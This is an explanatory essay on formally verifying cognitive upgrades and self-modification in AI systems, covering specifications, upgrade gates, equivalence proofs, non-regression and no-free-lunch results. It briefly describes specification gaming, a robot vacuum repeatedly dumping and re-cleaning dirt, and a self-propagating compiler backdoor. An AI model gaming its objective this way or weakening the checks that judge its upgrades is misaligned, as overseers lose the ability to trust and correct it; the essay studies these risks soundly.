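# Why "reasons better" has no formal specification, and what that means for verifying cognitive upgrades

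## Verification, specifications and cognitive upgrades

Formal verification is a branch of computer science in which engineers prove mathematically that hardware or software has a stated property. Ordinary testing checks a program only on the inputs someone chose to run, while a proof covers every possible input. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that use formal verification.

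An AI system may change its own reasoning or build a successor to replace itself, and someone has to judge whether the result will reason better before the change takes effect. Here, a *cognitive upgrade* is any change meant to improve how a system reasons, learns or understands, including its replacement by a successor. A proof of improvement would be the strongest assurance available, but "reasons better" has no agreed formal statement to prove.

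### The three inputs

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe verification as a procedure with three inputs:

- S, a model of the system, such as the text of a program;
- E, the *environment model*, a formal description of the world in which the system will supposedly act;
- Φ, the property to verify.

The verifier returns yes if S satisfies Φ in E, and no otherwise. If the answer is no, it usually also returns a counterexample, a run of the system in which Φ fails. If the answer is yes, some tools provide a proof that others can check. Wing writes the same scheme as E, M ⊨ P, where M is the system, P is the property and ⊨ means "satisfies". In her example, M is a program whose parts lock shared data, and P is the property that the program never reaches a deadlock, a state in which the parts wait for one another forever. A *specification*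 is a precise mathematical statement of what a system must do, such as Φ.

A verifier's "yes" is only as reliable as the environment model E and the specification Φ, which the verifier takes as given. This is acceptable for a device driver, because it interacts with its environment through a well-defined interface. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even define all the variables that belong in E. Designers could include every conceivable behaviour of the other drivers in E to be safe, but then the verifier would report so many spurious faults that its output would be useless.

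### A specification small enough to get right

Take a program that finds the leftmost position of a number x in a sorted list a of length n. Positions count from 0, so in the list [2, 5, 5, 5, 9] the leftmost 5 stands at position 1. E is the assumption that every list arrives in ascending order. Φ requires the program to return a number r such that one of two things holds:

- r = −1, and x occurs nowhere in a; or
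- 0 ≤ r < n, a[r] = x, and a[i] < x for every i < r.

For S, take binary search, which uses two markers, *lo* starting at 0 and *hi* starting at n. At each step the program compares x with the entry midway between them. If that entry is smaller than x, *lo* moves to the position just after it; otherwise *hi* moves to its position. When the markers meet, the program returns that position if x is there, and −1 if not.

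The proof relies on the fact that, at the start and after every step, all entries to the left of *lo* are smaller than x and all entries from *hi* onwards are at least x. The gap between the markers shrinks at each step, so they eventually meet. Every entry before the meeting point is then smaller than x, and every entry from that point on is at least x. If x is at that point, it is the leftmost x. Otherwise, x is not in the list.

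Without the last condition, that a[i] < x for every i < r, the specification is *too weak*, meaning that it allows wrong behaviour. A program searching for 5 in the list above may return 1, 2 or 3, and one could validly prove that a program returning 3 meets the specification.

Suppose instead that the author, thinking of lists without repeats, adds that every entry after r must be larger than x. That version is *too strong* because it rejects correct behaviour. The correct answer, 1, now fails because another 5 follows it, and no program can satisfy the requirement on this list. A subtler way to make the specification too strong is to omit from E the assumption that the list is sorted. Binary search then fails on shuffled lists that its users never meant to give it. The original version is *faithful* because it accepts exactly the behaviour intended.

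Even so, the proof treats *lo* and *hi* as ordinary whole numbers. If a machine stores them in 32 bits, *lo* + *hi* can overflow once a list has more than about a billion entries, and a program that computes the midpoint from that sum then fails. The proof is valid, but E omitted the machine's limit on the size of integers.

### What counts as an upgrade, and why check it first

Cognitive upgrades come in several kinds, which an automated theorem prover (a program that searches for mathematical proofs) can illustrate:

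- **Faster code for the same method.** The prover tries the same steps in the same order and finishes sooner.
- **A new search or inference method.** It explores the most promising lines first, where it used to follow each line to its end.
- **Retrained weights.** A neural network ranks the candidate steps, and further training changes the numbers inside that network.
- **New heuristics.** The prover gains a rule of thumb, such as trying induction first on statements about all whole numbers.
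- **New concepts.** It introduces a notion that its old vocabulary lacked, and states and proves lemmas in terms of it.

A self-improving system has particular reason to check a new version before switching to it, because that version will make all later decisions, including whether to switch back, and a fault in its reasoning may prevent it from noticing the fault. The risk also accumulates with each upgrade. If each of a hundred successive upgrades has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing damage, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) accordingly single out systems that modify themselves "possibly many times in succession" as a separate verification problem.

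Spot checks by the old version can't fully verify an upgrade. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, point out that a system can reason only abstractly about a more powerful reasoner. If it could predict each of its successor's answers, it would already have them. So it needs a general argument that the successor's answers will be good.

A *gate* is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed upgrade. It is *sound* if it accepts only improvements and *complete* if it accepts every improvement. Kumar and Fallenstein worked on a small version of such a gate for robots in Botworld, a simulated grid world in which robots can build and reprogram one another. A sophisticated, untrusted program suggests a command together with a proof that the command is no worse than a default. A short, trusted program checks the proof, then issues the command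 or falls back on the default. The Gödel machine, a design that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite worthwhile, applies the same idea to all of its own code. In Botworld, the programmers give "no worse" a definite meaning by supplying a utility function, a formula that assigns a number to each course of events, and without that function there would be no proof to check.

### Trying to write Φ for "reasons better"

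"Better" is hard to specify even for searching a sorted list. An upgrade might replace a left-to-right scan with binary search. On a million entries, the scan may need a million comparisons, while binary search needs about twenty. A natural *relational specification*, one that compares the new system with the old, would require the same answers in no more steps. Binary search fails this specification because the scan needs only one comparison to find an entry at the front of the list. To call binary search better, someone has to decide whether the worst case or the average matters, and over which lists.

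For a general reasoner, write S for the old system and S′ for the new. Requiring S′ to do at least as well on every problem is too strong, since one lost puzzle would sink an upgrade that gained a thousand. So take averages:

average of u(p, S′(p, t)) > average of u(p, S(p, t)), over problems p drawn from D.

Here D is a distribution of problems (how often each kind comes up), t is the time allowed, and u is a score for the answer. The line is fully formal, but it doesn't specify which D, t or u to use.

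Which system reasons better can depend on D, the distribution of problems they are tested on. Suppose the old system solves 70 per cent of algebra problems and 70 per cent of geometry problems, and the new one solves 90 and 40. If D is half algebra, the new system is worse, 65 against 70. If D is four-fifths algebra, it is better, 80 against 70. The new system is better whenever algebra makes up more than 60 per cent of D, but no fact about either system settles what the share should be. Wing raises this difficulty for machine-learned models in general. Traditional verification proves a property for all inputs, but a learned model is meant to work only on distributions that real-world phenomena produce, and someone has to specify those distributions. For a general reasoner, they would include problems that nobody has yet posed.

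Which system reasons better can depend on how much time they are given. One may win when both have a second and lose when both have an hour. A comparison at a single time limit t would miss this, but requiring a win at every t is too strict, just as requiring a win on every problem is.

The definition must also specify a baseline. An upgrade that doubles the computation may beat the old system as it stood, which is the obvious baseline, yet only match what the old system would have done with twice the time. Comparing each version with its predecessor can also lead back to the starting system. Suppose "better" means a higher score on most problems, and three systems score as follows on three problems: A gets 3, 2, 1; B gets 2, 1, 3; C gets 1, 3, 2. B beats C, A beats B, and C beats A, each on two problems out of three. A gate with this rule could therefore approve replacing C with B, B with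 A, and A with C. The average in the formula above avoids such circles, provided D, u and t stay fixed along the whole chain.

A mechanical checker can supply u, the standard for judging, when the output is a proof, and events will eventually supply it for a forecast. It is hard to see what would supply it for advice on which line of research to pursue.

### Answers that nobody can check

In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker challenged the assumption that a software tester has an *oracle*, some means of telling whether an output is right. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists, or if determining the right output is possible in theory but takes impractical effort. Some programs are non-testable because people write them to learn an answer they don't already know. Others print more output than anyone can check.

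Weyuker's remedies were partial. A tester can independently write a second program, which she called a pseudo-oracle, and compare its output with that of the first. If the outputs differ, at least one program has a fault, though agreement may only mean that both contain the same mistake. A tester can also run simple cases with known answers, or reject impossible results, such as a probability of 1.7, without knowing the correct value.

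A reasoner built to surpass its judges is a program people write to find answers they don't already know. The old version could serve as a pseudo-oracle, but a poor one, because most upgrades are meant to change some of its answers. A new version that always gave the same answers could only be faster or cheaper to run.

A program can lack an oracle and still have a specification. "Print the digit of π at position k" is exact even for a k beyond anything yet computed, and a proof can show that a program meets it when a test cannot. Seshia and colleagues address the harder situation, in which the specification itself is missing. They state that writing formal specifications for AI components is "hard, perhaps even impossible if the task involves a version of the Turing ...". A machine passes a Turing test if a human judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's, so success depends on the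 judge's own judgment. Their example is a module in a car that distinguishes humans from other objects. In lecture slides, Seshia reduces the problem to asking how one would specify "a car". *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) makes the same claim about perception, in which it includes conversation in natural language.

This is the judgement of experienced practitioners. No theorem proves that such a specification is impossible, and they respond by specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of the component. The judgement also doesn't carry over unchanged from recognition to reasoning, because some parts of reasoning, above all mathematical proof, have exact standards that recognising cars in pictures lacks. Good judgement about which question to ask or which analogy to trust seems much more like the Turing test, in that it has no exact standard.

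### Proving the wrong thing, failing to prove, and having nothing to prove

*Verification* shows that a system meets its specification, while *validation* shows that the specification describes what was wanted. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the software engineer Barry Boehm with the usual mnemonic, from 1984, in which verification is the question "am I building the product right?" and validation is the question "am I building the right product?"

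Russell and colleagues put a verification theorem in the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". They point out that a verified system can still go wrong, either because the assumptions are false of the real world, as with the 32-bit numbers above, or because the requirements are wrong. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might be required to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will meet that requirement by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. No further proof could have caught this mistake, because "desirable" has no formal definition to compare ψ with.

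The vacuum cleaner is an example of *proving the wrong statement*. This happens with a cognitive upgrade when u rewards something close to good reasoning, such as agreement with an answer key that contains errors. The gate then issues a valid certificate for a change that may be worthless, and only validation can fix the problem.

Having a statement but being unable to prove it is a different failure, with a milder and a more severe form. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, describes the milder form. Nobody has verified GCC, a widely used compiler, but people have verified other compilers, so the obstacle is cost. The essay hypothesizes that, given a good specification, verification is "not difficult, merely expensive". That hypothesis is harder to maintain for self-improvement. Results by Gödel and Löb show that no consistent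 formal system of the relevant strength can prove, as a general principle, that whatever it proves is true. Kumar and Fallenstein show that the obvious argument for trusting a successor with the same proof system needs that principle. They list partial ways around the obstacle, but these are expensive too. They guessed that a working Botworld agent would take four person-years, on top of more than 25 already spent on the underlying tools.

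The central problem in verifying cognitive upgrades is that there is no statement to prove. Galois's model case is the web browser. Nobody has a formal specification for it, and perhaps nobody could write a coherent one. The company also spent several years trying to formalise the PDF format, which has a published standard and many implementations. The resulting specification matched neither what real PDF readers do nor what its makers thought those readers should do. The essay's marks of a useful specification include broad agreement between designers and users, and stability when the system changes. "Reasons better" does badly on both, since an upgrade that brings new concepts may change what its users would count as a good answer.

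Better proving tools help only once there is a statement to prove. Galois expects that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, engineers will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel, then get stuck because they don't know how to specify anything else. In 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein had already called proofs about AI "premature" while its specifications remained unclear.

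## Parts of an upgrade that can be specified and proved

Although "reasons better" has no formal statement, many narrower properties of an upgrade do. Write *old* and *new* for the two versions of some component, and X for the set of inputs it may receive. An engineer can then ask for a proof of any of these:

- Correct arithmetic: for all numbers x and y in the permitted range, new(x, y) equals the result that mathematics defines, such as x·y modulo 2^64.
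- The same answers as before: new(x) = old(x) for every x in X.
- Bounded time and memory: on every x in X, new halts within N steps and uses at most M memory cells.
- No access outside a permitted region: in every run of new, every memory address that it reads or writes belongs to a set R.
- An unchanged interface: new accepts every input that old accepted, and its outputs meet every condition that old guaranteed to the programs calling it.

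The standard for the arithmetic comes from mathematics, and the standard for the answers and the interface comes from the old version. Engineers have to choose N, M and R themselves, but the choice is often easy. For instance, they can exclude the memory that holds the gate from R. A proof of the fourth property then shows that the new component can't overwrite the procedure used to judge the next upgrade.

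### Replacing a multiplication routine

Suppose a system multiplies two 64-bit numbers, x and y, by going through the binary digits of y one at a time and adding a shifted copy of x for each digit that is 1. A proposed upgrade, called new, uses the processor's ability to multiply two 32-bit numbers in one instruction. The specification is that for all x and y from 0 to 2^64 − 1, new(x, y) = x·y modulo 2^64, and new halts within N steps.

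The new routine splits each number into an upper and a lower half:

x = a·2^32 + b and y = c·2^32 + d, with a, b, c and d all below 2^32.

Multiplying out gives

x·y = ac·2^64 + (ad + bc)·2^32 + bd.

The first term is a multiple of 2^64, so it is zero modulo 2^64 and the routine never computes it. The routine adds ad and bc, shifts the sum 32 places to the left, and adds bd. The sum ad + bc can overflow a 64-bit register, as *lo* + *hi* did in binary search, but here the overflow is harmless because it changes the sum by a multiple of 2^64, and the shift keeps only the sum's lowest 32 bits.

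The routine has no loops, so its steps are easy to count. It uses four instructions to split the numbers, then three multiplications, two additions and a shift, so N = 10. This short argument covers all 2^128 pairs of inputs, which would take about 10^22 years to test at a billion pairs a second.

The proof doesn't cover which multiplications are worth doing. Suppose the system decides what to work on by multiplying each project's estimated chance of success by its estimated payoff. The new routine produces the same ranking sooner. If the system estimates the chances badly, the ranking is still bad and the proof is still valid. A specification that ruled this out would have to define which projects deserve attention, which is a large part of what "reasons better" means.

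### Searching for faster cryptographic code

*CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) applies both proof and measurement to code that does arithmetic modulo large prime numbers, which secure web connections and Bitcoin signatures both need. Experts often write this code by hand in assembly language, the human-readable form of machine code, because ordinary compilers produce slower versions.

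CryptOpt starts from a correct program and changes it at random, either by replacing an instruction with others that do the same job or by reordering operations. It times both versions on the actual processor and keeps the change if the program is no slower. A full search tries 1,000 changes on each of 20 starting programs, then another 180,000 on the best one.

Each change should preserve the program's answers, but a bug in the search could break them. A separate checker therefore compares the program the search finally selects with a reference program that a verified compiler has derived from the mathematical definition. It skips the intermediate versions because checking them would serve no purpose.

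The checker runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers. After an instruction adds y to a register containing x, for example, the checker records that the register contains x + y. It rewrites every expression into a standard form, partly by sorting the terms of each sum, so that x + y and y + x become the same entry in its records. If the two programs' outputs become the same entries, the programs agree on every input. Kuepper and colleagues proved the checker correct in Coq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, so nobody has to trust the search. Checking one program took between 0.06 seconds and a little over five minutes. The checker can be this simple because cryptographic code of this kind has no branches. The checker rejects any program that contains a jump.

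The resulting theorem covers several of the listed properties at once. The output locations contain the right values, the registers that the calling program relies on keep their contents, and memory outside the areas assigned to the program stays untouched. The theorem does not cover speed, which Kuepper and colleagues measured on ten processors. They found a mean speed-up of 1.74 over code compiled with GCC and 1.40 over code compiled with Clang. For multiplication on Bitcoin's curve, the speed-up over GCC was 2.62, but for multiplication on a larger curve, P-521, it was 0.97, a slight loss. The proof therefore guarantees that the new program's answers are correct, but whether it is faster can only be established by measurement, and only for the processors tested.

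Requiring the same answers can also be too weak a specification. If a program's running time depends on a secret key, an attacker may be able to work out the key by timing the program, even though every output is correct. Kuepper and colleagues point out that compilers sometimes optimise away the protections against such attacks. An equivalence proof would not catch this unless the specification also required running times to match.

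### Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler translates source code into machine code. A verified compiler comes with a proof that, for every source program p and every input x, the translated program gives the same output on x as p does. A compiler is itself a program, so p can be the compiler's own source code.

Let c be that source code, and let C₀ be a slow but correct machine-code version of it. Compiling c with C₀ produces a new compiler, C₁. By the theorem, with c in place of p, C₁ translates programs exactly as c prescribes, so it is correct too. It may also run faster, because the compiler has optimised its own code. The same argument applies when C₁ compiles c and, by induction, to any number of rounds. CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of the programming language ML, has compiled itself. CompCert, the best-known verified compiler for the language C, can't compile itself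 because its source code isn't written in C.

This is self-improvement with a guarantee that never weakens. It also avoids the obstacle from Gödel and Löb, because the theorem is about what programs compute and doesn't require a successor's proofs to be trustworthy. But the guarantee depends on C₀. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that plants a backdoor in other programs and copies the same trick into each new version of itself. This can happen even when the compiler's source code looks clean, so a proof about the source code alone would not rule it out.

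The improvement also stops quickly. If c always translates a given program in the same way, then C₁ and C₂ are identical, because each is c's translation of c. To go further, someone has to add a new optimisation to c and prove it correct, or the compiler has to search for better code, as CryptOpt does. With search, a faster compiler can try more candidates in the same time, so one improvement may lead to another for a while. These improvements don't change what the compiled programs compute.

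### When the answers should change

Equivalence is convenient to specify because the old version supplies the required answer for every input. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) says that specifying what a neural network should do is a difficult problem, "at most partially solved", but that equivalence to an older network is comparatively easy to formalise.

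However, requiring the new version to match the old one also preserves the old one's mistakes. Suppose the old multiplication routine had a bug and returned 0 for x = 2^63 and y = 1. A corrected routine would no longer satisfy new(x, y) = old(x, y), so a gate that required equivalence would reject it. A gate that checked for x·y modulo 2^64 would accept it, because the correct product doesn't depend on either routine.

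A proof of equivalence can certify an upgrade that does the same thing in fewer steps, but not one that gives better answers. Proving that answers are better requires a separate standard, such as arithmetic, a proof checker, or the utility function of an agent that must prove its expected utility will rise. No such standard exists for much of what retrained weights, new heuristics and new concepts change.

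### Non-regression and lost answers

A less restrictive requirement allows answers to change as long as nothing gets worse. For a set of tasks T, *non-regression* is the relational specification

for every t in T, if old solves t, then new solves t.

Suppose an old system solves 800 of 1,000 tasks and a new one solves 850. The new system solves 90 tasks that the old one failed, but fails 40 that the old one solved. A gate that enforced non-regression would still reject the new system, because each of those 40 failures violates the specification.

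Non-regression is useful because it needs no weights for comparing tasks and it holds along a chain of upgrades, so the last version still solves everything the first one did. A weaker requirement that tolerates a few losses per upgrade doesn't guarantee this. If each of ten upgrades may lose 10 tasks, the last version may fail on 100 of the 800 tasks the first one solved, even if the total number solved rose with every upgrade.

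However, non-regression doesn't require any improvement, since an exact copy of the old system satisfies it. It still needs a definition of "solves". If T is a list of 1,000 tasks, no proof is needed, because one can run both systems on all of them. A proof becomes valuable when T includes tasks that nobody has tried.

Lost answers are common in practice. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls them *negative flips* and measures them as a share of all test cases, which gives 4 per cent in the example above. Some later work divides by the cases the old system got right, which gives 5 per cent. Yan and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice on the same data, changing only the random starting values. Both versions were 78.3 per cent accurate, but they differed on 10.4 per cent of the images. Replacing one with the other would lose correct answers on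 about 5 per cent of the images and gain them on about as many, leaving average accuracy unchanged.

Language models behave in much the same way. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of two small models 2,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, ten times each. Accuracy rose from 44.9 per cent in Qwen 2.5 to 47.7 per cent in Qwen 3, but this small gain combined 15.3 per cent of questions that became reliably easier for the model with 12.7 per cent that became reliably harder. Shuffling the version labels at random could have produced as many losses, so the count alone isn't strong evidence of a systematic decline. But the typical change on these questions was nine answers in ten, far too large to be sampling noise. Llama 3.1 also gained and lost answers relative to Llama 3, although Cacioli's counts for that pair are inconsistent. The paper gives gains of 11.0 per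 cent and losses of 10.3 per cent of all questions in one place, but elsewhere lists 321 gains and 270 losses, or about 16 and 13.5 per cent.

Cacioli's results also show that "solves" needs a careful definition when a system's answers are partly random. For the Llama pair, a single run of each version missed 42 per cent of the questions on which performance had reliably changed, and a quarter of the flips it did find were not reliable changes. A gate that compared single runs would therefore miss some real losses and report some false ones.

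### Preventing losses

Researchers have tried to build non-regression into training. Yan and colleagues penalised departures from the old model, with extra weight on examples the old model got right. When they retrained one classifier this way, negative flips fell from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29 to 30.47 per cent. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) recounts that Xie and colleagues started with a formal requirement that the flip rate be zero or below a fixed constant, then relaxed it into an extra term in the training objective. This term encourages non-regression but doesn't guarantee it.

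Protecting old answers can also make new ones harder to learn. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with classifiers that have to learn additional categories. Its method preserves the margin by which the correct old category outscores the others, but may cause the model to learn the new categories less well.

Another approach is to keep the old model and return to it whenever the new one is likely to have regressed. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in six updates of open language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, and measures of how far the two versions had diverged often helped with code and harder mathematics, but no signal worked everywhere. In one trial, sending the riskiest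 10 per cent of programming problems back to the old model gave a net gain of 1.8 points. Other trials showed no clear gain, because some of the new model's correct answers were also replaced with wrong ones from the old model.

A mechanical checker for answers makes this guesswork unnecessary. A combined system can run the new system first and return its answer if the checker accepts it, and otherwise run the old system. The combination solves every task that either system solves, which in the example is 890 of the 1,000. This holds for every task, regardless of how the two systems work internally, provided there is time to run both. Non-regression is therefore provable for an automated theorem prover, though running the combination takes some extra computation.

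### Proofs about trained networks

The multiplication routine was easy to verify because someone designed it step by step. Training produces a neural network as a large collection of numbers, with no accompanying explanation of why they work. For a pair of networks f₁ and f₂, researchers have used two main definitions of equivalence on a set of inputs X:

- ε-equivalence: for every x in X, the distance between f₁(x) and f₂(x) is less than ε.
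- Top-1 equivalence: for every x in X, both networks give their highest score to the same category.

Early proofs covered very small networks. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) mentions two networks that read 64-pixel images of handwritten digits and had a total of 84 ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so each unit has two modes, and 84 units allow up to 2^84 combinations, or about 2 × 10^25. Good methods rule out most of these without checking each one. But Teuber and colleagues proved that checking top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete, as others had already shown for ε-equivalence, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

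If the two networks have similar weights, tracking the difference between them from layer to layer takes less work than analysing each separately. Teuber and colleagues tried this on networks that classify sprays of particles at CERN, with some connections pruned. Their tool was typically more than 300 times faster than a leading general-purpose verifier. This method doesn't help with top-1 equivalence, so they proposed requiring agreement only where the old network is confident. That makes larger regions of inputs verifiable, but it also requires the new network to repeat the old one's confident errors.

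Parts of a proof about a network sometimes still hold after a small change to the network. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses such parts to verify a compressed version of the original network. This worked well after quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits, but less well after pruning, which can disturb the pattern of active units that the old proof relied on.

Proofs are possible for much larger models if the weights don't change. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) presents a tool that proves two implementations of the same model equivalent, in 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 and 350 seconds for a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters. Such a proof would cover an upgrade to the code that runs a model, but not one that retrains the model.

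### Proving that a network is accurate

Equivalence proofs compare a network with its predecessor. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead compared networks with the truth. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. Their theorems have the form

average of f(l, M(t)), over pairs (l, t) drawn from D ≥ b,

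where M is the network, t an input, l the correct answer, f a scoring function, D a distribution of inputs and b the guaranteed score.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so one way to prove how accurate a network is is to try them all, which takes roughly 2^47 arithmetic operations.

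Gross and colleagues found a shorter proof by looking inside the networks. Each network gives far more weight to larger numbers and copies the number with the most weight to its output. Using this structure, they showed that if a network correctly handles certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also handle related lists with four. This reduced the number of operations by a factor of about four million, to about 2^25, and still guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent. Even shorter proofs guaranteed much less. The best of them needed 2^21 operations but guaranteed only about 70 per cent, and some variants guaranteed practically nothing.

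The guarantee shrinks because a proof must cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Small unexplained irregularities in the weights mostly cancel in practice, but without an explanation of why, the proof must cover the case where they all push in the same direction. The possible error then multiplies from one part of the network to the next. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why the errors stay small, which would be a serious problem for larger models.

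Later work has extended the method, but still only on toy tasks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats it as a general test of explanations, in which a verifier takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation of how it works, and returns a worst-case accuracy. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have since obtained informative guarantees for networks that do modular addition and related algebraic operations, and more detailed explanations gave better guarantees. That paper looks for ways to simplify the analysis of larger networks, but has not yet turned them into a formal proof.

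A gate can accept an upgrade on this basis only if the accuracy guaranteed for the new network exceeds the actual accuracy of the old one. Suppose the new network is 99.92 per cent accurate but the proof guarantees only 95.3. The gate can certify it as better than a network with 90 per cent accuracy but not one with 97, although it is better than both. The claim that it is better than the second network can be formally specified and is true, but it is difficult to prove.

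More powerful proof methods could close that gap, but they would not supply f or D. Gross and colleagues describe their template as covering any aspect of performance "for which we have a formal specification". The obvious specification for picking the largest of four numbers gives every input a single right answer and makes all inputs equally likely. A general reasoner has no such obvious choice of f and D.

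## Defining better reasoning as better results

Several researchers have nevertheless tried to define good performance for reasoners in general. Their definitions ignore how a system reasons and count only what it achieves. The simplest is the average score over a distribution of problems, which for a system S is

Σ D(p) · u(p, S(p)), summed over all problems p,

where the weights D(p) add up to 1 and u, as before, rates the answer S(p).

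### Two predictors and four sequences

In a tiny case, we can write out every weight in D. A source produces two bits. A system receives the first bit and predicts the second, scoring 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. One system, the repeater, predicts that the two bits will match, and another, the flipper, predicts that they will differ.

| Sequence | Repeater | Flipper | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
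|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | right | wrong | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 11 | right | wrong | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 01 | wrong | right | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 10 | wrong | right | 0.25 | 0.1 |

Each predictor is right on two of the four sequences, so both score 0.5 with equal weights. With the unequal weights, the repeater scores 0.8 and the flipper 0.2. Giving the large weights to 01 and 10 instead would swap the scores. As with algebra and geometry, the ranking depends on the weights, and the repeater scores higher exactly when 00 and 11 together have more than half the weight.

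### No free lunch

The tie under equal weights is a small instance of the *no-free-lunch theorems*. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves one version by counting the functions that assign one of k outputs to each of n inputs. If a learner has seen the correct outputs for m inputs, k^(n−m) functions still fit them. For any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions give each possible output, so any guess the learner makes is right for 1/k of them.

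The best-known version is about search. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider algorithms that look for a high or low value of an unknown function f by trying one input after another. For any two such algorithms a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over all functions f,

where m is the number of different inputs tried and d is the list of values found there. Any score that depends only on d therefore has the same average for both algorithms. On that average, an algorithm that always climbs towards higher values is no better at finding a maximum than one that always descends.

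The theorem has limits that matter for upgrades. It counts the inputs tried and ignores running time, so faster code for the same method is still an improvement. It also doesn't cover methods such as branch and bound, which use known structure in the problem to rule out whole groups of solutions. According to Igel and Toussaint in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, the theorem holds for a finite set of equally likely functions exactly when shuffling any function's values among the inputs always produces a function in the set. They consider practical problem classes unlikely to meet this condition.

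The usual reply is that the real world is not a uniform mixture of problems. Most functions in the full set are patternless, and *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) records the objection that many of them would never arise in practice. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter object to the uniform weighting itself because it amounts to assuming that training data are no evidence about anything else. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share much of their structure, and that the built-in preferences of neural networks suit that structure well.

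The reply is correct as far as it goes, and Wolpert and Macready granted its premise from the start. They answered that structure alone doesn't favour any algorithm. Someone has to know what the structure is and choose the algorithm to suit it. In the two-bit case, learning that the weights are unequal doesn't help until one learns which sequences have the larger weights. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, makes the same point with a further theorem, which shows that all search algorithms tie again when their performance is averaged over every possible weighting of the problems.

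A system can learn the weights from experience only if it starts with some bias. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born computing some function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs, with every function equally common. A creature survives the day only if it returns that day's input unchanged. After three days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. On the fourth day, with a new input, one in 19 of them survives, the same as by chance. They argue that evolution works in the real world because simple mechanisms were more common than others to begin with.

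Wolpert finds the same gap in ordinary scientific practice. Cross-validation chooses among learning methods by testing each on data held back from training and keeping the best. *Anti-cross-validation*, which keeps the worst, does equally well when averaged over all functions. Wolpert doesn't recommend it, and no scientist would use it, but he writes that the assumption that would justify the universal preference for cross-validation has "never been formalized". People can agree completely about which of two methods is better and still have no D to put in the formula that a gate needs to prove an improvement.

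*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that any claim of general learning ability presupposes a distribution of tasks, whether or not anyone states it.

### One set of weights for everything

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to fix the weights once and for all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then turn this into a formula. An agent π and an environment μ take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's *universal intelligence* is

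Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E.

- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Since E is infinite, its environments can't all have equal weight. The formula halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of program length. This is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. The formula gives higher scores to agents that expect the simple rule.

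The measure also ranks some easy cases sensibly. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, and a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. The maximum score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

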